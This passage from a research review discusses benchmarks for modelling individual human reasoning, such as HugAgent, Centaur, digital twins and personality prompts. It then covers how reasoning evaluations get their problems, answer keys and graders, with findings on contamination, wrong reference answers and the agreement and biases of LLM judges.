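| Importance of privacy | 1–5 | 4 | 3 to 5 |
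| Importance of freedom | 1–5 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| Importance of whether the policy would last | 1–5 | 1 | 1 or 2 |

There are 1,386 of these items. Because the scoring is lenient, random guesses are right 43.1% of the time. When only exact matches count, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores 35.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which comes first under the lenient scoring, drops from 68.6% to 27.4%.

### How much models gain over the majority

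Two weeks after the first session, 18 people answered some of the questions again. Li and colleagues kept the results for 13 of them after checking that their demographic details were consistent. Their new answers matched their earlier ones about 85% of the time on both tasks. The table compares this ceiling with the most common answer and with several models. The formula above gives the shares of the gap closed.

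| Predictor | Belief-state accuracy | Gap closed | Belief-update accuracy | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 65.8% | 0% | 58.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.3% | 50% | 58.2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 77.2% | 60% | 59.0% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 74.7% | 47% | 63.1% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.4% | 40% | 67.1% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 56% | 67.6% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0% | 54% | 68.6% | 38% |
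| The same people, two weeks later | 84.8% | 100% | 85.7% | 100% |

The models were fairly good at predicting what people already thought. They were much worse at predicting how people would respond to a change, and some barely beat a baseline that always guesses the most common answer. When Qwen2.5-32B was given only the five interview exchanges that a simple search ranked most relevant, its belief-update accuracy fell to 51.9%, well below the baseline.

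The gap between models and people on belief updates is unlikely to be due to chance in who took part. When Li and colleagues repeatedly resampled the 54 participants, the 95% range for the best model ended at 72.7%, while the range for retested people started at 80.9%. The ranges overlapped for belief states. Accuracy also varied widely between participants, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranging from 33% to 91% on belief updates. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

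The benchmark also scores whether a model correctly predicts which way a person's rating moves. In the 2025 version, the majority baseline got this right 59.8% of the time, more often than any model, apparently by always predicting no change. In the revised version, predicting whether a rating moves counts for 30% of the score, and predicting which way it moves counts for 70%. The second part includes only cases where both the actual and predicted ratings moved, so a predictor that always predicts no change can score at most 30%. The baseline fell to 17.9%, while the models scored between 71% and 83%.

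This change makes the models look better than their accuracy suggests. The new measure is part of a combined index on which random guessing scores 0 and the retested people score 100. Llama 3.3 70B scores 70 on the index and the majority baseline scores 4, although their belief-update accuracy differs by only nine points. A model of one person also has to predict when that person won't change their mind. A useful extra baseline would be to repeat each person's rating from before the scenario.

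### Whose interview helps

A model could beat the baseline because an interview tells it about the topic, not about the person. To separate the two, Li and colleagues changed what the models saw:

| Information about the person | GPT-4o, belief states | GPT-4o, belief updates | Qwen2.5-32B, belief updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic details only | 58.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Own interview, same topic | 74.7% | 63.1% | 59.0% |
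| Another person's interview, same topic | 54.5% | 39.3% | 38.2% |
| Own interview, another topic | 58.6% | 44.6% | 33.1% |

On belief updates, GPT-4o scored 23 points higher with the person's own interview on the topic, but no higher with someone else's. This is good evidence that it was using information specific to the person, but not all of that information was spoken reasoning, because the prompt with the person's own interview also included survey answers.

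The 23-point difference is also an overestimate of how much knowing the person helps. With demographic details alone, GPT-4o did slightly worse than random guessing and far worse than the 58.2% scored by giving the most common answer. It evidently had a poor idea of how people in general use these scales. With the right interview, it beat the most common answer by only five points. A fairer test would include the group's usual answers in the prompt and measure how much adding the interview helps.

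An interview on one topic helped GPT-4o little on another. Compared with demographic details alone, an interview about healthcare raised its belief-update accuracy on surveillance by about one point, from 48.2% to 49.5%. An interview about surveillance raised its accuracy on zoning by about six points, and one about zoning raised its accuracy on healthcare by about seven. Qwen2.5-32B did better with someone else's interview on the same topic than with the person's own interview on a different topic.

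People's values do carry over between topics, so a better model might be able to use them. One participant opposed cheaper apartments out of fear of crime, and supported cameras because they might prevent it. Li and colleagues also looked closely at four individuals. For one of them, GPT-4o's belief-update accuracy was 39.0% with demographic details, 83.9% with an interview on another topic and 91.7% with an interview on the same topic. For another, accuracy stayed at 30.0% with the interview on a different topic. These cases show that transfer is possible, but the four people were hand-picked, so we can't tell from them how common it is.

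Even within a topic, a model may be picking up a person's general position without following the argument for it. In a test with 23 people's views on surveillance, Li and colleagues kept the first seven exchanges of each interview and replaced the rest with questions and answers about the weather. A Qwen model did as well as before, and sometimes slightly better. Removing the first seven exchanges made it do much worse. Interviews tend to open with broad questions, such as whether the person supports the policy and why, so the early answers may contain most of what the model needs. Longer interviews did not help GPT-4o with belief updates either, as its accuracy was 64.2% with five exchanges and 63.1% with twenty or more.

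### What HugAgent leaves open

The ceiling is based on data from only 13 people. In the 2025 version, which kept 10 participants, it was 83.1% for belief states and 88.2% for belief updates. With a few more participants, one figure rose and the other fell by two or three points, so small differences in how much of the gap a model closes mean little.

The test treats people's own reports of what influences them as the correct answers, but those reports can be mistaken. Someone may also give the same mistaken reason twice, which would raise the ceiling even though the reason is still wrong.

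HugAgent scores ratings and short judgements, not whole traces. A model could correctly predict an 8 for cameras and a 4 for privacy without being able to write the argument this participant would make. The models were better at predicting opinions than at predicting the importance of the reasons behind them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly predicted 75.1% of opinions and 67.4% of reasons, and Qwen2.5-32B correctly predicted 72.3% and 54.8%.

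The 2025 version added 50 synthetic participants, with 1,478 items, to try to avoid the uncertainty about people's real reasons. Each participant was a program with a scripted network of beliefs, for example that cameras reduce crime and that less crime raises support. Fixed rules determined how a change in one belief affected the others. Li and colleagues wrote the rules, so they knew the correct update exactly and could produce as many test items as they liked. They used the synthetic participants for scale and controlled stress tests, and warned that they were no substitute for studying people.

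The scripted participants were also hard to predict. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest belief-update accuracy on them, 61.2%, compared with 54.6% for choosing the most common answer. Predicting them tests whether a model can recover a known rule from a conversation, but real people may not follow rules of this kind. The revised version bases its main scores on the human data alone.

### Centaur: many people's choices, but not their words

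HugAgent has detailed explanations from a few people. In contrast, Psych-101, the dataset from *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025), contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychological experiments. Each record describes one person's whole session in plain language, for instance a series of choices between two slot machines and the points each choice earned. The dataset links a person's choices within a session but includes no spoken reasoning.

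Binz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on these records to make a model called Centaur. They computed the ordinary fine-tuning loss only on the tokens that recorded people's choices, so Centaur learned to predict behaviour and not the experimenters' instructions.

Centaur was trained on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested on the other 10%. Before predicting each choice, it was given a record of what that person had done so far. Its average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for specialised models from psychology. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57% for the choice the person actually made. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments used for that comparison.

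Some of this advantage probably comes from adapting to the person. The specialised models used one set of parameters for everyone, while Centaur could pick up a participant's habits from earlier choices. When Binz and colleagues withheld those earlier choices in two experiments, Centaur did only about as well as the specialised models and reached about half of the estimated ceiling. With the earlier choices, it went well above that ceiling, which was possible because the estimate ignored patterns that run from one choice to the next. But some of those patterns may be common to everyone, such as avoiding an option that has just lost points. Giving Centaur another participant's history, as in HugAgent, would help separate shared patterns from personal ones.

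Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play through whole experiments by itself. In one, players choose a spaceship that usually, but not always, flies to a particular planet, where they look for treasure. Some people mainly repeat choices that paid off, some take the ships' usual routes into account, and others do both. Centaur's games covered the same range. This shows that it can reproduce the variety in a population, but not that it can predict how a particular person will play.

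### Criticisms of Centaur

Centaur's critics doubt that its predictions reveal much about thinking. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that Binz and colleagues did not test the model severely, that it lacks the most basic limits of human cognition, and that successful prediction is not explanation.

The second objection has the most striking evidence. Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* reports that the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly manage about seven, and that it could be prompted to respond in one millisecond. Centaur's training data included a digit-memory experiment in which people ran into this limit. This is a serious problem for simulating an individual, because a person's limits stay in place when the experiment changes and Centaur's may not.

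*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition. Centaur specifies no mechanism behind the behaviour, and the same method would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not people produced them.

The original paper partly answers these objections. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on three kinds of problem they had deliberately left out of its training data: a familiar task with a new cover story, a task with an extra option, and logical reasoning problems. In each case, Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than the original Llama did. These are real tests of generalisation, though much less demanding than asking for 256 digits.

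Binz and colleagues illustrate explanation with a case study in which people chose between two products after seeing four experts' ratings. DeepSeek-R1 was given the data and generated the hypothesis that people choose the product with more positive ratings and break ties by trusting the most reliable expert. As a formal model, this rule scored 181.7 on a measure of fit where lower is better, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. They then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not, where people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A new model that combined the two considerations scored 71.7, matching Centaur, and is simple enough to interpret as a theory.

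The case study is good evidence against the claim that prediction cannot help with explanation. The researchers used Centaur to find where their theory was failing, then supplied the better one themselves. The study does not show that Centaur itself weighs the experts' ratings as people do. Binz also suggests using Centaur to try out experiments before recruiting participants, and predicting how a group will behave may be enough for that.

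### Digital twins and personality prompts

A digital twin is a model set up to answer as one particular person would, using data about that person. Twin-2K-500, a dataset for building digital twins, contains the answers of more than 2,000 people to more than 500 questions each, or over a million linked answers, compared with HugAgent's 1,742 items. Researchers can build a twin from some of a person's answers and test it on the others.

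Li and colleagues object that such datasets mostly record fixed answers rather than how a person's reasoning develops. Two people might both rate security cameras 8 out of 10, one because she fears burglary and the other because he trusts the local police. Their digital twins could give identical answers until there is a scandal at the police station. A survey can ask about such changes only if its designers think of them in advance, whereas people in an interview can bring up the police without being asked.

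Personality prompting does not need linked answers. In *Giving AI Personalities Leads to More Human-Like Reasoning*, Nighojkar, Moydinboyev and colleagues (2025) wanted models to reproduce the full range of people's answers to reasoning problems, including the wrong ones. They showed people pairs of statements and asked how far the first supported the second, with six options from "absolutely must be false" to "absolutely must be true". Two of the options separate uncertainty due to strong reasons on both sides from uncertainty due to no reasons on either, which a single middle option would merge.

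They then gave language models the same problems with prompts describing different personalities, based on five standard traits such as openness and extraversion. Each prompt had a weight that determined how often its answer entered the final pool. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best solutions, adjusted the weights until the pool resembled the human answers. The models matched the human distribution significantly better with weighted prompts than with a plain prompt. Llama and Mistral models did better than GPT models. Personas had only a limited effect in Kamath and colleagues' study of probability judgements, but that study did not tune weights to fit human answers.

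The weights describe the pool of answers, not any one participant. To apply the method to individuals, researchers would have to use some of each person's answers to choose a prompt for that person, then check whether the prompt predicted the person's remaining answers better than the most common answer did.

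## Human and model-made standards for grading reasoning

An evaluation of reasoning needs problems, a reference answer or solution for each, and a way to grade responses. People, models or ordinary programs can supply any of these. A label such as "expert-written benchmark" is therefore incomplete, since experts may have written the questions while a model grades the answers.

### An evaluation without people

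*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models make the same logical mistakes as people. It uses the erotetic theory of reasoning, which holds that people treat what they hear as raising a question, keep a list of possible answers, and drop some of them too early when new information seems to favour another. Suppose a woman is either quiet and clever or tall and athletic, and she is quiet. The theory predicts people will conclude she is clever. This doesn't follow, because she could be quiet, tall and athletic without being clever.

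No person took part in any of the three stages:

| Part of the evaluation | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Problems | A program altered and combined premises from a small bank, kept problems for which the theory predicts a fallacy, and set them in stories about subjects such as alchemy |
| Reference | A logic solver worked out whether an answer follows from the premises, and a second program worked out whether the theory predicts it |
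| Grading | GPT-4.1-mini translated each answer into formal notation, so that the two programs could check it |

The team ran 38 models on 383 problems. On average, 40.6% of a model's answers were logically correct, and models with higher ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on models' replies, did no better. But a larger share of the higher-rated models' wrong answers tended to match the predicted fallacy (a correlation of 0.36). Reversing the order of the premises, which often stops people from making the mistake, significantly reduced fallacies in most of the models.

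The logical grades are sound as long as GPT-4.1-mini translates accurately, and spot checks found no mistakes. The comparison with people is weaker, because no one tested people on these 383 problems. An error counts as "human-like" if the theory predicts it. People do make this kind of error. In an earlier experiment, 60% accepted the wrong conclusion in a similar problem about playing cards. But checking whether the theory is wrong about some of the new problems would require human answers to them.

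The Oxford group's research began closer to human data, with a small set of problems that had support from published experiments (HAILab, *Humans In Humans Out*). Using 61 such problems, Koralus (2023), in *Humans in Humans Out*, found that human-like fallacies rose from 18% in GPT-3 to 34% in GPT-4. The later study found no such rise in the overall number of fallacies, only in their share of the wrong answers. The newest models it tested date from early 2025, so we can't infer much about current models from either result.

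### New problems and altered ones

GSM8K's grade-school problems are public, so a model may score well on them partly because they were in its training data. Two projects from 2024 tested this in different ways.

Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI built GSM1k by having people write about 1,200 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised it.

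For GSM-Symbolic, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates. In a template for the pencil problem, Maya would buy *b* boxes of *n* pencils, give away *g*, and share the rest with *f* friends. The key is then

$$\frac{bn - g}{f + 1}$$

A program can fill in the template with thousands of sets of numbers that divide evenly, and each new problem comes with its answer. The template's human author supplies the "+ 1" that counts Maya. If the author forgot it, every answer key would be wrong.

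Changing the numbers lowered most models' scores. Adding an irrelevant detail, such as saying in a problem about pencils that five of them are shorter than the rest, lowered some scores by up to 65%. These scores are now out of date, since current models solve nearly all ordinary grade-school problems. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) treats such tests as saturated and uses university-level proofs instead.

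Both methods remain useful for harder tests. A freshly written set can reveal whether a model has memorised older problems, but it is expensive and loses its value once it leaks. Templates are cheap to refresh and show whether a model depends on particular numbers or wording. However, a thousand versions of the pencil problem still test only one way of combining the steps.

### Wrong answers in the key

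Hard questions are especially vulnerable to errors in the answer key. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 very difficult questions from specialists in many fields. A question went forward for review only if leading models failed to give the answer in the key. A question with a wrong key could pass this test because a model that answered it correctly would be marked wrong.

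Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answer keys, and the models solve 90% of the other 950. The filter keeps the 95 sound questions that the models fail, along with nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. The error rate rises from 5% among the submissions to about 34% in the benchmark.

Audits have found substantial error rates in benchmark reference answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports on a check by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, which found that published literature contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers. The benchmark's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. The benchmark's organisers later ran their own check and put the error rate at 18%. In physics, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues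 (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, closely examined 99 questions and found 16 reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed the whole benchmark, passing 668 questions unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 unresolved. Some revisions changed only the explanation, so not all 1,143 questions had wrong answers. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5% on items where the question or answer changed, and from 33.4% to 43.3% on the full benchmark. The seven models in the published comparison each gained between 8 and 12 points and stayed in the same order.

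Part of this gain may come from how the team looked for errors. They used models' answers as one sign that an answer key might be wrong, and correcting a key that models disagree with is especially likely to raise their scores. People made the final decisions, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Comparing an answer key with models' answers is still an easy way to find mistakes in the key. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, flagged exam questions on which at most one model agreed with the key. A manual review then found that the key was wrong on two of the 25 multiple-choice questions in a high-school exam. This method can't find an error that the models share with the key.

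### One official solution, several right ones

A correct reference can also lead to unfair grades. A marking scheme for the pencil problem that gives a point for "finds that there are 36 pencils" would penalise someone who shares out the boxes first, although that method is valid. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues dropped a question about metal fatigue from Humanity's Last Exam for a similar reason. The answer depended on an assumed maximum number of load cycles, and the key used 10 million, although 1 million is an equally standard choice.

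Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, measured how references affect model judges. Five models marked GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 school and textbook physics questions, and the team compared the average of their marks with human marks:

| What the models saw | Average error, as a share of the available marks |
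|---|---|
| Question and answer | 12.7% |
| Official solution as well | 8.3% |
| Deliberately false solution as well | 31.6% |

Individual human markers were off by 5.1% on the same measure. The official solution mostly helped the models catch wrong answers. Without it, all five gave full marks to 13 answers that people had given zero, and with it, to only 2. But the number of fully correct answers that all five gave zero rose from 9 to 12. One question asked how much longer a 100-metre pitch is than a 100-yard one. The official answer was 9.4 yards, and the models rejected the more exact 9.361.

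A reference answer can also make a judge seem better at checking reasoning than it is. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues had eight models look for errors in 237 physics solutions. Telling the models the right answer raised their detection of flawed solutions by 30 percentage points when the final answer was wrong, but there was no evidence that it helped when a solution reached the right answer through a false step. The models were largely comparing final answers. When the team told seven of them that some solutions' wrong answers were known to be correct, they flagged those solutions 66 points less often.

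Removing the reference solution can make grading too lenient. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that a judge with neither a reference solution nor a marking scheme gave weak proofs an average of 1.7 points too many on a scale from 0 to 7. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) uses a better method, grouping reference solutions by approach, writing a separate marking scheme for each group, and matching every proof to the approach it follows. Proofs that use a known alternative are then not graded against a scheme written for a different approach. A proof that takes a new approach still has no matching scheme, so the grader has to work out whether it is valid.

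### Model judges and experts on full proofs

Gonzalez and colleagues made one of the largest comparisons of model judges with experts. Five models attempted 272 university-level problems, and 48 people with doctoral-level training graded the proofs, which took more than 1,000 hours. Seven model judges then graded the same proofs. These are the results for three of them:

| Grader | Proofs passed | Share passed of the proofs that experts failed |
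|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% |

DeepSeek-V3 passed nearly the same share of proofs as the experts, but often passed different ones. It failed 12.3% of the proofs that the experts had passed, which partly offset the flawed proofs it passed. It disagreed with the experts on about one proof in five overall. A similar pass rate is therefore weak evidence that a judge can replace an expert.

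The errors also varied by subject. Several judges were too generous in combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct an object and show that it has the required properties. Some were too harsh in complex analysis, where experts accept proofs that leave out routine steps.

Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, got more encouraging results on olympiad problems. Each judge saw a reference solution, and a score of at least 6 out of 7 counted as a pass. Most of the proofs were bad, so a judge could agree with the experts 71.5% of the time by failing everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

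$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement, and *p*ₑ is the rate expected if the judge and the experts each assigned passes at random at their own pass rates. For GPT-OSS-120B, *p*ₒ was 0.875 and *p*ₑ was about 0.56, which gives a kappa of 0.72.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Kappa | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.72 | $0.0016 |
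| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.66 | $0.0035 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.68 | $0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default setting | 84.0% | 0.66 | $0.035 |
| Failing every proof | 71.5% | 0 | $0 |

With only 200 proofs, the differences among the four models could be due to chance. The more expensive models did match the experts' ranking of the proofs slightly better.

Combining judges can make grading much stricter. On the full set of 1,000 proofs, Grayzel counted a proof as passed only if three cheap models all passed it. This rule let through 45 of the 659 proofs that experts had failed (about 7%), but it also rejected 76 of the 341 that experts had passed. A developer choosing traces for training may well accept that tradeoff, because discarding a sound proof usually does less harm than keeping a flawed one.

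Splitting the grading among specialised judges also helps. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a single general judge agreed poorly with human labels. Five specialised judges, one for the final answer and four for different kinds of faulty step, did far better, with an F1 score of 0.93.

Some automatic graders agree closely with experts on average. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 between its proof grader and experts. But *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), which used this kind of grader on competition proofs, warns that such graders can be less accurate on AI-written work. This is a serious limitation because developers most need to grade AI-written proofs.

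### Do model judges prefer model-like writing?

Model judges' scores seem to depend more clearly on certain formatting than on whether a model wrote the text. Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no preference for proofs from a judge's own model family, with effects between −0.014 and +0.033 on a 0-to-1 scale. But two of their weaker judges gave somewhat higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting (correlations of about 0.16), while GPT-5.2 Pro did not.

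*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested formatting more directly by showing 30 pairs of texts to two people and five model judges. In each pair, one text had headings, bullet points and similar markup, and the other was plain prose. The people chose the formatted version 57% of the time, and four of the five models chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did. The sample is small, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

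In the physics-marking study, the pattern by authorship was reversed for essays. Human markers gave human and AI essays nearly the same average mark, 66.2 and 66.4, while the models generally marked the AI essays lower. In *BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal reasoning, the correlation between human and model marks for the correctness of the result was 0.76 on human-written solutions and 0.62 on model-written ones. The lower correlation could reflect a bias, or model-written solutions may be harder to grade.

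Wording affects grades most where there is no definite answer to check. According to *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), changes in writing style altered two open models' grades for essays but hardly affected their grades for mathematics or programming. A developer who uses such a model to select explanations for training may therefore choose them for their style.

### Turning speech into search graphs

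Models can also annotate human reasoning, a task that has long been the bottleneck in think-aloud research. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Speech-recognition software transcribed the recordings, and a language model converted each transcript into a graph of the player's search. Each node is a set of numbers still available, and each edge is an operation the player considered.

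Suppose the numbers are 2, 3, 4 and 6, and a player says, "Six fours, twenty-four. That leaves two and three. Two threes... no. Three take away two is one. Times one." One coder might record this path:

{2, 3, 4, 6} → {2, 3, 24} → {1, 24} → {24}

Another might count "two threes" as a step and add a branch from {2, 3, 24} to {6, 24}. The graphs then differ by one node and one edge. To score the disagreement, the researchers divided the number of edits needed to turn one graph into the other by the total number of nodes and edges in the larger graph. Here that is 2 / (5 + 4), or 0.22.

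Two of the researchers coded 50 transcripts by hand, and the team compared their codes with those of seven models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came closest, but every model agreed with the two researchers significantly less than the researchers agreed with each other. Each researcher took a little over 8 hours, so one person would have needed about 816 hours to code all 4,947 usable transcripts. Claude coded them in under two hours for $74.

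The graphs show information that the answers alone would not. People solved only 20% of the problems that require division, compared with 59% of the others, and 47% of those who failed such a problem had never tried dividing. A coder can notice that division is missing without getting every branch right.

Finer distinctions are less reliable. In Claude's graphs, players who set one subgoal, such as first trying to make 12, succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 53% for players who set none. The patterns for subgoals were weaker or no longer significant when DeepSeek V3 or Llama 4 Maverick coded the transcripts. Those two models also made more errors, so Claude's result may be the right one. But a conclusion that depends on the choice of coder needs support from a larger set of human-coded transcripts.

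### Scale, consistency and competence

The case for model judges is that they can grade far more work than people can, apply the same standard each time, and are now better at the subject than most available human graders.

Model grading is much cheaper than expert grading. The experts in *QEDBENCH* spent roughly 45 minutes on each proof, which at $45 an hour would cost about $35. GPT-OSS-120B's grades cost a fifth of a cent each. But a developer still needs expert grades to find out how good a judge is, and the result may not hold for new material. Of Grayzel's three cheap judges, Gemma-4-31B was the worst on one set of olympiad-style proofs and the best on another.

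A model can grade the same proof differently on different attempts. GPT-OSS-120B's agreement with experts ranged from 82.9% to 87.5% when it graded the same 200 proofs four times. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, a Nemotron model's grades correlated with human grades at 0.56 when it graded each proof once, and at 0.73 when the researchers averaged five attempts. Averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias. Gemini 2.5 graded the same proofs 0.34 points higher than Gemini 3.1 did, so changing the judge partway through a study could look like a change in the models being tested.

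Human markers can be far less consistent. The five who marked the physics essays barely agreed on which were better, with an average rank correlation of 0.05. When the models saw five sets of marked examples, their average marks came within 3.2 points of the human average, while the human markers differed from one another by 6.8. But the models' ranking of the essays had almost no relation to the human one. The models had learned what mark an essay usually gets, and the human marks were too noisy to show whether the models could tell a good essay from a bad one.

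Competence is the hardest claim to test, because it is usually measured by agreement with people who also make mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with experts 85.5% of the time when judging proofs. Suppose the experts' mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If the experts grade 90% of proofs correctly, the model is right about 94% of the time, and so is more accurate than they are. If the experts grade 99% correctly, the model is right only about 86% of the time.

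How reliably experts grade reasoning depends on what they have to judge. In a pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, six physicists annotated the same solutions. Pairs of them agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% on whether there was an error, but only 43% on exactly which step contained the error. When a model disagrees with one expert about the step, the model may well be right.

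Grayzel had GPT-5.5 regrade 40 disputed proofs without seeing the earlier grades. It agreed with the experts on 22 and with the cheap judges on 18. Many of the disputes were about conventions, such as whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it. Knowing more mathematics does not settle such questions, so someone has to set the convention before people or models start grading.
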